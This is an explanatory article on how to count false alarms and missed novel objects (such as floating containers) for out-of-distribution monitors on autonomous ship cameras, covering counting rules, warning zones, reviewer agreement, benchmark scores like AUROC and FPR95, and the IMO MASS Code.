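# Measuring false alarms and missed novel objects in ship-camera monitors

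## What the monitor does and why its errors are hard to count

Ships that steer themselves or are steered from shore depend on software that finds vessels, buoys and people in camera images. This software, called a perception model, learns from labelled images and can identify only the kinds of object the labels cover. The labels may not cover other things found at sea, such as lost cargo containers, drifting docks and sheets of ice. An out-of-distribution monitor ("the monitor") is separate software that runs beside the perception model. It scores how unlike the training data each camera image, or part of an image, is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold.

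The monitor can err by raising an alarm when nothing unusual is there, or by failing to raise one when a novel object lies ahead. A novel object is a physical object that matters to navigation and belongs to a kind absent from the training data. Anyone who wants to rely on the monitor needs to know how often each error happens. Counting false alarms mostly takes patience, but counting missed objects is much harder, as following a single image through the system will show.

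### One image, from camera to response

Take a coastal ferry with a forward camera. A shipping container floats ahead of it, half under water, with one edge above the surface.

The image goes to the perception model. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) sorted their images into seven classes: red buoy, green buoy, human or kayak, commercial vessel, leisure craft, sailboat with the sail up and sailboat with the sail down. A container fits none of these, so a perception model with those labels may detect nothing and treat the container as water, or detect something and call it a commercial vessel. Both outputs are wrong but have the same form as a correct one, so the navigation software has no basis for treating them differently.

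The monitor receives the same image. If it computes a score of 0.31 and the threshold is 0.24, it flags the image. Because the camera delivers many images of the same container, the software merges nearby flagged images into one alarm, which goes to the operator or to the autonomy system. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) describe a system they ran in a Norwegian harbour. An alarm in that system starts a short, cautious manoeuvre in which the vessel holds its position or follows one of a few paths that the software has already checked for open water. A remote operator can take over with a joystick at any moment, but operators need time to do this, so a correct alarm can still come too late.

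If the score were 0.20, none of this would happen, and the ferry would continue with a picture of the sea in which the container was missing or mislabeled.

### Where the score comes from

One way a monitor can detect novel objects is to use the classifier's own confidence. A classifier produces one raw output per class, and its last step, the softmax function, turns these into shares that add up to one. The monitor can treat a low top share as a sign of novelty. But softmax divides everything among the listed classes, even when the object fits all of them poorly. Raw outputs of 12, 8 and 8 give the first of three classes a share of 96%, and so do raw outputs of 5, 1 and 1, although the match is far weaker. Becktor and colleagues describe softmax shares as commonly over-confident. They used an energy score instead, the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw outputs, which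 is about −12 in the first case and −5 in the second. They also ran the classifier ten times on each image, switching off each neuron with a 10% probability in each run, and used the spread between runs as a further sign of doubt.

The score can also come from the distance between the new image and a store of ordinary ones. Christensen and colleagues had a vision-language model, GPT-4o, describe in one sentence the objects and hazards in each image that matter to navigation. A second model turned the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor compared this vector with 1,000 stored vectors from ordinary images, and the score was one minus the highest cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The researchers scored every stored image against the other 999 and set the threshold at 0.2375, the level that 95% of the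 scores did not exceed. This choice puts about one in twenty of the stored ordinary images above the threshold. The monitor can also fail before the comparison starts, because a description that leaves out the container reads like an ordinary one and gets a low score.

A monitor can also use a model of empty water, which needs no list of object classes. One approach trains a network to compress and rebuild images of obstacle-free water. The network rebuilds waves well but a container badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images serves as the score. Cvenkel, Ivanovska and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Obstacle Avoidance in USVs via Anomaly Detection and Cascaded Datasets*, also trained on obstacle-free images but compared learned image features instead of rebuilt pixels. They steered a boat by hand along the Ljubljanica river in Slovenia, trained two detectors on 600 colour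 images without obstacles, and set the thresholds using 32 annotated images. Such a detector treats every obstacle as an anomaly, including a boat that a perception model would recognise, so novelty is broader here than in the ferry example. Its known weakness is a familiar-looking object in an unusual place, such as a tree in the middle of the river.

### Two errors and two rates

Whatever the source of the score, a test of the monitor sorts every item into one of four cells.

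| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel item** (the container) | Correct flag | Miss |
| **Ordinary item** (open water, a known buoy) | False flag | Correct pass |

The true-positive rate is the share of novel items (the top row) that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary items (the bottom row) that it flags. If a test has 50 images with novel objects and 1,000 without, and the monitor flags 45 of the images with novel objects and 30 of the others, the true-positive rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 3%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so reducing false flags this way usually means missing more novel objects.

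Cvenkel and colleagues describe the false-negative rate, the share of obstacles missed, as the probability of running over an obstacle, and the false-positive rate as the probability of an unnecessary stop. These descriptions are only approximate, because their test counts obstacles in single images and a moving boat gets many images of the same obstacle.

Their results show how much two detectors can differ on the same images. The June test images contained 886 annotated appearances of obstacles on the water. The detector PaDiM missed 272 of them and produced 270 false detections, while CS-Flow missed only 11 but produced 1,438 false detections. PaDiM has the higher F1 score, a common measure that weighs misses and false detections equally, at 69.4% against 54.7%, although it missed about 25 times as many appearances. Whether it is the better choice for a ferry depends on how much worse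 a collision is than a needless stop, which the F1 score does not take into account.

### Why misses go uncounted

False alarms can be counted because each one leaves a record. The system logs the time, image and score, and the operator checks the camera view and finds, for example, sun glare on a wave. At the end of the month, someone can add up the cases and review the doubtful ones.

A miss produces no such entry. The image of the container, with its score of 0.20, is one of thousands of low-scoring images, and the alarm log for that hour looks the same as it would for empty water. People learn of the miss only if a lookout sees the container, another sensor picks it up, or the hull strikes it. If the ferry passes thirty metres to one side and nobody is looking, the miss stays unknown.

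A false alarm can happen at any time under way, but a miss can happen only when a novel object is in the water. A ferry that sails 3,000 hours in a year and meets no container provides 3,000 hours of evidence about false alarms and none about misses. It would record zero misses whether its monitor was perfect or disconnected.

In the river study, Cvenkel and colleagues followed the June test by running the same detectors on images from September, in much worse weather. PaDiM found only 38 of 1,567 obstacle appearances, and its F1 score dropped to 4.6%. CS-Flow, trained on the same 600 images, still found 1,013. But PaDiM's false detections also fell, from 270 to 40, on a slightly larger set of images, so someone who could count only false alarms would have concluded that it had improved almost sevenfold. The researchers could tell that PaDiM had missed so many obstacles because they had annotated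 them beforehand, but a ferry company has no such annotations for its daily crossings.

This uneven evidence also affects how people adjust a monitor in service. Each false alarm irritates the crew and gives them a reason to ask for a higher threshold. No one complains about the misses that the higher threshold causes, so the daily record contains no reason to lower it.

### What the MASS Code asks for

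Both error rates matter to regulators. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which is printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, an autonomous or remotely operated system "should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD", or operational design domain, which the Code defines as "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". Christensen and colleagues had quoted almost the same requirement from a 2024 draft, so its substance did not change in the final version.

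The Code gives a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" its domain as an example of an event that calls for an alert. If one system leaves its domain but the ship can still operate within its stated capabilities and limits (its operational envelope), the Code treats this as a degraded state. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state and be able to notify the crew and remote operators.

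The Code does not settle whether a floating container takes a perception model outside its domain. Its examples of domain limits are geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed and wave height. A ship can check all of these with ordinary instruments, and a container on a calm, clear day breaks none of them. But a perception model that has no class for the container is not operating as intended, which fits the wording of the definition. Christensen and colleagues point out that a learned model's region of competence is implicit in its training data, which makes it hard to write down as a list of conditions. On that view, a monitor covers the part of the domain that ordinary instruments cannot measure. This reading is reasonable, but a flag state's administration would have to accept it when it approves a ship.

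The administration would also have to decide what error rates are acceptable. The Code's chapters on operational context, alerts and navigation set no numeric limit for false or missed alerts. The chapter on alerts does call for a design that can minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones, and for no more than one alert per situation where practicable. The company seeking approval agrees evaluation criteria with the administration, on the principle that the ship should be as safe as a conventional one. They need measured error rates to do this.

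IMO's record-keeping provisions call for storing logged data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decisions. Such a log will include alarms, but the company will be able to find misses only if it also keeps the camera footage and has people search it, and 30 days is a short time to do that.

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. The Code applies to cargo ships, so it doesn't cover a passenger ferry like the one in the example, but the measurements would be the same on a cargo ship with the same camera and monitor.

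### How thin the public evidence is

Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no other work dealt with anomalies in onboard camera perception for autonomous ships. That claim is slightly too strong, given the Slovenian river study and the Danish work on classifier confidence, but neither gives an error rate for a ship in service. The river study covers one stretch of water in two months of one year. Becktor and colleagues drew their outliers from six standard image collections, which include surface textures, house numbers and general scenes, so a score that works on those outliers may not separate ships from containers. The published test of the harbour monitor used 100 ordinary images and ten artificially edited scenes.

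All of these tests count images, or obstacles within images. To calculate a false alarm rate per voyage hour, researchers need continuous footage of known length and a rule for merging flagged images into alarms. To calculate a miss rate, they need a known number of passages past real novel objects. The published image counts do not provide the data for either rate, so they cannot show how often the ferry's operator would get an alarm on an ordinary crossing, or how many containers the ferry would pass without an alarm.

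## Defining a novel object, an alarm and a miss before counting

Two people can watch the same hour of footage and report different error rates for the same monitor because they use different counting rules. One might count a gull as a novel object while the other doesn't, or one might count eight flagged images as eight alarms while the other counts them as one. A team has to write its rules down before it scores any data, because almost every rule has a version that makes the monitor look better. In *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) give an example from the detection of attacks on industrial control systems. They fixed their thresholds and main criteria before scoring each new series of attacks, and stored a digital fingerprint of the settings so that any later change would show.

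### What counts as novel

The simplest definition is that an object is novel if its class is not on the perception model's label list. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call this novelty in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They distinguish it from covariate shift, where familiar objects appear under changed conditions such as blur or strong light, and from adversarial attacks, where someone alters an image to fool the model. A label list is easy to check, but it gives odd results for objects that closely resemble a listed class. For example, the seven classes that Becktor and colleagues used include red and green buoys, so a yellow buoy would be novel to their classifier.

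Changed conditions are harder to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step marks where the images stopped being ordinary. Low sun and thickening fog cause the same problem on a ferry. Restricting the term "novel object" to physical objects avoids this problem, but an alarm in fog then counts as false even if the perception model was failing at that moment.

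Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors whatever their cause, so they define an input as out-of-model-scope if the model gets it wrong. To see how far this differs from novelty, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every item from an unlisted class and accepted everything else. Across 18 tests, the median share of the classifier's errors that it caught was below 93%. The errors it missed were on items from listed classes, which it accepted by design. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same definition because it avoids the argument over what is out-of-distribution.

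There is a strong case for counting model errors when the object is known. A kayak is on the label list, so if the perception model overlooks it and the monitor stays silent, a test based on the list records no error. But model errors are a poor basis for the main count on a ship. Errors differ between versions of the model, so retraining changes what the monitor is supposed to catch, and the figures from before and after an update measure different tasks. Counting model errors also requires the correct answer for every image. Guérin and colleagues call the calculation easy because they work with labelled datasets, but a ship's daily footage is unlabelled.

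Neither definition deals with relevance. A gull may be absent from the label list, and the model may call it a sailboat, but no ship needs to avoid it. Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2025) address this in *MarUCOD*, which describes a Korean system for military coastal surveillance. The system looks for "unknown but concerned" objects, meaning unfamiliar objects that the user would want to hear about. Its detector runs at a low threshold to pick up anything object-like. A second network then removes objects on the coastal land, and a clustering step sorts the remaining detections into known and unknown. The researchers say that one of the main difficulties is the lack of a clear line between concerned and unconcerned objects. Their system relies heavily on position to separate the two, discarding objects on land and keeping those at sea. A ferry needs a finer test, because gulls and plastic bags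 also float on the sea.

Under the definition used so far, a novel object is one that is missing from the label list and passes a test of relevance. To apply this definition, the team needs a dated copy of the list and one question for reviewers, such as whether a competent watch officer would change course or speed to avoid the object. An officer would do so for a container or a drifting tree trunk, but not for a gull. Fishing nets, seaweed and thin ice each need a written decision. A net, for example, might count because it can foul a propeller. The team records errors on known objects, such as the overlooked kayak, in a separate column and uses them in the ship's safety case, but not in the monitor's score.

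### When the obstacle detector sees the object anyway

If the perception model mistakes the container for a commercial vessel and the monitor raises no alarm, the ship still steers round it, so the missing alarm does no harm on that occasion. The team has to decide whether to count this as a miss.

*MODS* (Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for small unmanned boats, provides a precedent for ignoring the label. It scores object detectors once requiring the correct class and once ignoring it, on the grounds that a boat can plan a path around an obstacle without identifying it. Ignoring the class raised the best detector's F1 score on the whole images from 0.125 to 0.178.

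A monitor's results are clearer when kept separate from the obstacle detector's. Suppose a ship passes 20 novel objects. The monitor raises an alarm in time for 14 and misses six, and the obstacle detector reports four of those six at the right position. The missed-novelty rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and the share of objects that neither system reported in time is 2 out of 20, or 10%. A ship owner needs both figures, but only the 30% describes the monitor. Crediting the monitor with the detector's four successes would hide a weakness that matters whenever the detector fails. A correct position with a wrong label can also mislead, because navigation software might predict that an object labelled "commercial vessel" will follow the rules of the road.

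Likewise, if the monitor raises an alarm for a container that the detector has already found, the alarm is not false even if the crew learned nothing from it, because the container is a novel object.

### Choosing the unit

An error count also depends on what the team counts. Counting pixels, the smallest unit, poorly reflects how errors affect navigation. Bovcon and colleagues point out that a small patch of water wrongly marked as an obstacle in the boat's path affects steering, while a larger error on the upper part of another large boat that is mostly well marked does not. Counting images inflates the numbers, because a container in view for two minutes gives 120 results if the monitor scores one image per second. Tracking software can link these results into one object, but if spray briefly hides the container, the software may lose it and start a second track.

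The counting unit that best fits the ship's problem is the encounter, meaning one passage of one novel object through the zone where the ship would have to react. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) used a comparable unit in *MARMOT* to test monitors for self-driving vehicles. They sent a small rover round a taped track and counted each recording once, as alarm or no alarm, because they assumed the first alarm would trigger a response and later ones would add nothing.

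After choosing encounters, the team also needs a rule for turning flagged images into alarms. The invented log below covers ten minutes on a ferry and contains 40 flagged images. The ferry's monitor scores one image per second, about the top speed of the harbour monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested. Under a 5-second rule, a flagged image joins the current alarm if it comes no more than 5 seconds after the previous flagged image. A 30-second rule extends that limit to 30 seconds. The strictest rule also uses a 30-second limit, but starts an alarm only at the third flagged image in a row.

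| Time (min:s) | Flagged images | Cause | 5-second gap | 30-second gap | Three in a row, 30-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:05 | 1 | Sun glint | Alarm 1 | Alarm 1 | None |
| 2:10–2:17 | 8 | Sun glint | Alarm 2 | Alarm 2 | Alarm 1 |
| 2:30–2:35 | 6 | Sun glint | Alarm 3 | Alarm 2 | Alarm 1 |
| 4:20 | 1 | Breaking wave | Alarm 4 | Alarm 3 | None |
| 6:00–6:09 | 10 | Container | Alarm 5 | Alarm 4 | Alarm 2 |
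| 6:25–6:34 | 10 | Container | Alarm 6 | Alarm 4 | Alarm 2 |
| 8:12–8:13 | 2 | Gull | Alarm 7 | Alarm 5 | None |
| 8:40–8:41 | 2 | Gull | Alarm 8 | Alarm 5 | None |
| Total | 40 | | 8 alarms | 5 alarms | 2 alarms |

The monitor, its threshold and the sea are the same in every column. Excluding the alarms on the container, the 5-second rule gives six false alarms, the 30-second rule gives four, and the strictest rule gives one. A supplier could therefore cut the reported false alarm rate to a sixth by changing the rule, without improving the monitor. Under the strictest rule the crew would hear fewer alarms, but the alarm on the container would come two seconds later. Ayerdi and colleagues similarly smoothed scores over the last ten images to stop a single odd image from raising an alarm. The test should use the same rule that the ship's software will use in service. If the team also keeps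 the raw list of flagged images, anyone can recount the alarms under another rule.

### Matching alarms to encounters

Lengthening the gap further, to two minutes, merges all 40 flagged images into a single alarm that runs from 1:05 to 8:41, about three quarters of the log. This alarm overlaps in time with the ferry's only container, so a careless count gives perfect detection and no false alarms. But the alarm began with sun glint almost five minutes before the monitor first flagged the container, and the crew received no new signal when the container appeared.

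Ozbek and colleagues measured this effect in a detector that combined four sources of data from an industrial test plant. When any overlap between an alarm and an attack counted as a detection, the detector found 96.3% of attacks. When each alarm could match only one attack, and each attack only one alarm, the figure fell to 12.3%. The detector had produced very few alarms, the longest of which lasted 3.8 hours and covered many attacks. It was in alarm for 93–95% of the time outside the labelled attacks.

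Ozbek and colleagues describe one-to-one matching as a deliberately conservative check and do not propose it as a universal definition. It suits ships well, with some additions. The alarm should start while the object is in view, and the image region that triggered it should contain the object, because a glint to port may coincide with a container to starboard. A second alarm on the same container is neither a second detection nor a false alarm, but the team should log it as a repeat because it still takes up the operator's attention. The team should also report the share of voyage time spent in alarm, to identify a monitor whose alarm is almost always on.

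The team can count novel objects within a stated distance of each other, say 100 metres, as one encounter. When a ship loses cargo, several containers may drift together. If each alarm could match only one object, one alarm about five containers would count as one detection and four misses. That would penalise the monitor for following the MASS Code's call for one alert per situation.

Software that merges neighbouring detections within one image creates the same ambiguity in space. To count the false detections in a merged patch, Bovcon and colleagues subtract the width of the real obstacles from the width of the patch, divide the rest by 1.1 times the width of the largest obstacle, and round down. If a patch 100 pixels wide contains one boat 40 pixels wide, the remaining 60 pixels divided by 44 give 1.4, so the patch counts as one correct detection and one false one.

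### The zone and the deadline

An alarm helps only if it comes while the ship can still respond. The MODS benchmark defines a danger zone within 15 metres of the boat, the distance it covers in ten seconds at 1.5 metres per second. The results depend heavily on the area evaluated. When class labels were ignored, the four object detectors in the benchmark had F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.18 on whole images and between 0.93 and 0.97 inside the zone, because most of the objects they missed were small and far away.

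A 15-metre zone would be useless on a larger vessel. A ship at 12 knots moves 6.2 metres per second and crosses 15 metres in about two and a half seconds. The zone has to follow from the ship's speed and the warning time that it needs:

distance = speed × warning time

If the ship needs 90 seconds, the distance is 6.17 × 90, or about 556 metres. The harbour vessel that Christensen and colleagues used normally runs at 2 knots, so it covers only 93 metres in that time.

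The warning time is the sum of the time the monitor needs to raise the alarm, the time the operator needs to understand the situation and take control, and the time the ship needs to turn or slow down. Trials of the particular ship can supply its manoeuvring time. The operator's time is the least certain. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. They also cite *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025), whose survey about conventional merchant ships suggests that takeover takes minutes, including the walk to the controls, and varies widely. Survey answers are weaker evidence than timed trials, and an operator already seated at a remote station doesn't need to walk to the controls. Still, the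 difference between the two results greatly affects the size of the zone. With 5 seconds for the monitor and 55 for the ship, a 30-second takeover gives the 90 seconds above. A three-minute takeover raises the total to 240 seconds and the distance to almost 1.5 kilometres.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised one or three simulated vessels and had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary, people did worse with three vessels, and the shorter time materially affected the outcome. Veitch and colleagues also distinguish a handover, in which the automation detects the event and passes control to the operator, from a takeover, in which the operator has to notice the event unaided. A timely alarm allows a handover, but a miss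 leaves only the takeover, so a warning time measured in handover trials is of little use for predicting what happens after a miss.

Some systems, like the one in the harbour, start a manoeuvre before the operator responds. If trials show that the manoeuvre alone keeps the ship safe, the deadline can be shorter. The test plan should state who or what has to respond before the deadline.

If the deadline is long, an object may still be too far away for the camera to resolve. For example, a camera might have 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, and a container 12 metres long might show half a metre above the water. At 556 metres the container is about 40 pixels wide and less than two pixels high. Shrinking the zone could improve the monitor's results, but it would not shorten the ship's stopping distance. If low objects are invisible at the deadline, the test should count them as misses, and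 the owner can respond with a slower speed, a better camera or another sensor.

The zone also needs a shape. MODS uses a circle, which suits a small boat that can turn in any direction. For a ship that holds its course, a corridor along the planned track fits the definition of an encounter better, since an object 400 metres off the beam requires no reaction. An alarm on such an object counts as neither a false alarm nor a detected encounter.

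In the invented log, suppose the ferry makes 12 knots and the container is 560 metres ahead at 6:00. Under the 5-second and 30-second rules, the alarm starts at once, just before the 556-metre limit. Under the strictest rule, it starts two seconds later, at 548 metres, and the encounter becomes a miss. Because a difference of eight metres can change the result, the team should record the distance at which each alarm started as well as whether it was in time, so that others can apply a different deadline. It should also record late alarms separately from encounters with no alarm. Both are misses, but a faster computer might fix late alarms and would not help when no alarm starts at all.

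Sometimes an object appears too late for the monitor to give a timely warning, as when it drifts out from behind a moored ship 200 metres ahead. In their simulator tests, Ayerdi and colleagues ignored any failure that came after fewer than 100 images of normal driving. For a ship monitor, it is better to list such encounters separately than to drop them, because the ship can still hit these objects.

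### Deciding what caused each alarm

After the software merges the flagged images, people review each alarm and decide what caused it. This review, called adjudication, needs a short list of classes.

| Class | Examples | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Novel object | Container, drifting dock | Correct alarm |
| Known or irrelevant object | Sailboat, listed buoy, gull | False alarm |
| Water or light effect | Glint, wake, foam, drops on the lens | False alarm |
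| Unresolved | Dark shape too distant to identify | Both ways, as below |

The gull does not fit neatly into any of the four classes, because it is a real object but is neither known to the model nor relevant to the ship. Widening the second class to include it is simpler than adding a fifth. If the perception model had overlooked or mislabelled a known object, the reviewer should note that the alarm was useful, even though it counts as false. Reviewers should see the footage from before and after the alarm and any radar data, but not the monitor's score, which could sway them.

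Unresolved cases are easy to count in the monitor's favour, and benchmarks often leave them out. Bovcon and colleagues marked 5.1% of their annotated images as incompletely labelled and counted no false detections in them, and they excluded some image regions altogether. Ozbek and colleagues likewise did not treat every unmatched alarm as false, because an attack can have effects outside its labelled period. This is reasonable in a benchmark that compares detectors on the same images, but it could make a ship's reported error rate too low, since glare and darkness make alarms hard to explain and may also cause them.

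A safer rule is to count false alarms with and without the unresolved ones and publish the range. Suppose the monitor raises 50 alarms in a month: 3 from novel objects, 9 from known or irrelevant objects, 30 from water or light, and 8 unresolved. The number of false alarms lies between 39 and 47, and the company should use 47 when it checks the monitor against a limit. If the monitor raised no alarm for an object that reviewers can't identify, they should calculate the miss rate twice, once counting the object as a missed novel object and once leaving it out, and compare the higher rate with the limit.

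Two reviewers should judge the same alarms independently, at least on a sample, to check whether the team's rules produce consistent answers. Raw agreement is misleading when most alarms come from glint, because two people who nearly always answer "water or light" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 alarms and agree on 82. The first assigns 5, 20, 65 and 10 alarms to the four classes in the order of the table, and the second assigns 7, 18, 63 and 12. Multiplying the two reviewers' shares for each class and adding the products gives a chance agreement of 46%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.67.

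Overall agreement this high can still hide poor agreement on the smallest class. If both reviewers saw a novel object in only 3 alarms, and just one of them saw one in another 6, they disagree about 6 of those 9 alarms. The team should therefore report agreement on novel objects separately, and rewrite the definition if that agreement is poor.

Discarding disputed cases would be a mistake. For one image collection, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept only images that two annotators had both marked as out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues object that this leaves open what to do with less clear images, and that images people find difficult are not necessarily difficult for a network. A third reviewer can settle disagreements about alarms, and any still disputed go into the unresolved class, where they widen the published range.

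## What AUROC and other benchmark scores tell you

Researchers usually test a monitor on a set of ordinary images and a set of novel ones, and report one number for how well the monitor's scores separate the two sets. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed the field in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and found no work that left it out. A ferry company can infer less about alarms on a crossing from an AUROC of 95% than it might expect.

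### Four scores worked out by hand

Suppose a monitor scores ten images. The four with a novel object score 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. The six ordinary ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. With four novel images and six ordinary ones, there are 24 pairs to compare. The novel images at 0.90 and 0.70 each outscore all six ordinary images, the one at 0.55 outscores five, and the one at 0.30 outscores three. The novel image scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores give about 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

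AUROC is named for the area under a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. When the threshold is above 0.90, the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the threshold drops past each score, the curve rises by a quarter if the image is novel and moves right by a sixth if it is ordinary. The curve's height is 0.5 at the ordinary image that scored 0.60, 0.75 at those that scored 0.40 and 0.35, and 1 at the last three. The area under the curve is (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6, or 83% again.

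FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that flags 95% of the novel images. Flagging three of the four novel images reaches only 75%, so the threshold has to drop just below 0.30 to flag the fourth. The monitor then also flags three of the six ordinary images, so FPR95 is 50%. FPR95 can depend on a single faint object. Without the image that scored 0.30, it would be 17% and the AUROC would be 94%.

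Average precision depends on precision, the share of flagged images that are novel. The precisions at the four novel images, from the top of the ranking down, are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and their mean is 83%. The match with the AUROC is a coincidence. If the test contained ten copies of every ordinary image, the precisions would be 1/1, 2/2, 3/13 and 4/34, and the mean would fall to 59%, but AUROC and FPR95 would not change. Many papers report a nearly identical quantity as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve.

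Object-level F1 needs a threshold and a rule for matching detections to objects. Treat the ten scores as belonging to regions that the monitor has marked in its images, four of which each contain a different novel object. The formula is

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false detections + missed)

At a threshold of 0.50, the monitor finds three objects, misses one and makes one false detection, so F1 is 6/8, or 75%. Suppose the images also show a fifth object, for which the monitor marked no region. This object has no score, so an AUROC calculated over the regions stays the same, but F1 falls to 6/9, or 67%. If the threshold is then lowered to 0.25, the monitor finds a fourth object but makes three false detections instead of one, and F1 is still 67%.

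F1 suits object-level scoring because it doesn't require counting true negatives, and there is no way to count the non-objects in a stretch of empty water. Organisers of boat-camera contests already score obstacles individually, as in the segmentation challenge in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025). One of its eight classes of moving obstacle is a catch-all "other", but that class is labelled and therefore known, so a high score there is not evidence that a method can find novel objects.

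### Two monitors with the same AUROC

In a hypothetical test, two monitors each score 100,000 ordinary images and 100 novel ones. Monitor A scores 90 of the novel images above every ordinary image. It scores the other ten, which show low, dark objects, below every ordinary image. Monitor B scores all 100 novel images above 90,000 of the ordinary ones. It scores the remaining 10,000 ordinary images, which show sun glint, above every novel image. With either monitor, a random novel image outscores a random ordinary one 90% of the time, so both have an AUROC of 90%.

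At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that scores one image a second flags an ordinary image about once every three hours. In the test, it flags ten of the 100,000 ordinary images. Monitor A also flags 90 of the novel images at this rate. Monitor B flags none of them, because it scores all 10,000 images of glint higher than any novel image.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
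| Novel images flagged at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0% |
| FPR95 | 100% | 10% |
| Average precision | 90% | 0.5% |

FPR95 ranks monitor B, the useless one, above monitor A. To flag 95% of the novel images, monitor A has to flag some of the low, dark objects, and a threshold that does so also flags every ordinary image. Average precision ranks the two correctly by a wide margin, but this depends on the test having a thousand ordinary images for each novel one. With equal numbers, monitor B's average precision would be 76%. Novel objects are far rarer on real voyages than in most benchmarks, so a published average precision will usually be too high for a ship.

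These monitors are extreme cases, but they show the limits of what an AUROC can guarantee. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor with an AUROC of 90% can flag anywhere from none to about 90% of the novel images. Only an AUROC above 99.99% guarantees that a monitor flags any novel images at that false-positive rate.

### Whose examples set the threshold

AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, while a ship's monitor uses only one. FPR95 describes a single threshold, but finding that threshold requires a set of novel images that resembles what the ship will meet, which an operator doesn't have. The operator does have ordinary footage, which Christensen and colleagues used to set the threshold in the harbour.

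The choice of threshold can greatly change how many novel images a detector misses, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed with two published detectors. Both used classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was ODIN, the method from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which they tested on photographs of house numbers. ODIN missed 18.5% of these when the researchers used the same photographs to find the threshold that made its two error rates equal. It missed 50.9% when they set the threshold to flag 5% of the ordinary images, though with that threshold it missed only 4.3% of the images from another collection. They recommend setting one threshold, either on ordinary images or on a separate set of novel ones, and keeping it for every test.

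FPR95 also has two meanings. The 2017 ODIN paper treats ordinary images as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of novel images that pass as ordinary when the threshold is set to pass 95% of ordinary images. An operator would want to know this miss rate. Other papers treat novel images as the positives, as in the worked example above. Becktor and colleagues report both versions and point out that researchers cite one another's figures without saying which version they use.

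Their results come from SHIPS, a ship dataset with about 11,000 training images and 3,000 test images in the seven classes listed earlier. They used the standard collections of textures, scenes and house numbers as outliers.

| Method on SHIPS | AUROC | Outliers missed when 5% of ship images are flagged | Ship images flagged when 95% of outliers are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 87.6% | 54.7% | 48.6% |
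| Energy score with artificial outliers in training | 90.5% | 32.3% | 44.2% |
| The same, averaged over ten runs with dropout | 92.4% | 30.6% | 39.4% |

The paper's headline result is a 44% improvement in FPR95, which here means the share of outliers missed. The share of ship images flagged fell by only about a fifth. An AUROC of 92.4% makes performance look better than either error rate does. At one image a second, flagging 5% of ordinary images would produce a flag every 20 seconds on average, and the best of these methods would still miss three outliers in ten.

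### How hard the test objects are

The same monitor can get very different scores depending on what the testers count as novel. Becktor and colleagues tested one method on CIFAR10 against six outlier collections. When set to catch 95% of the outliers, it also flagged 0.2% of the ordinary images if the outliers came from one collection of scenes, and 31.5% if they were textures.

The ranking of methods can also change between datasets. That method included logit normalisation, a training technique that stops a classifier from lowering its training error just by making its raw outputs larger. On CIFAR10 it more than halved the average share of ordinary images flagged, from 27.7% to 12.0%. On SHIPS the same combination flagged 62.5%, which was worse than the plain classifier and among the worst results, so CIFAR10 would have been a poor guide to choosing a ship's monitor. The researchers suspect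 this is because the SHIPS dataset is fairly small and dominated by certain kinds of vessel.

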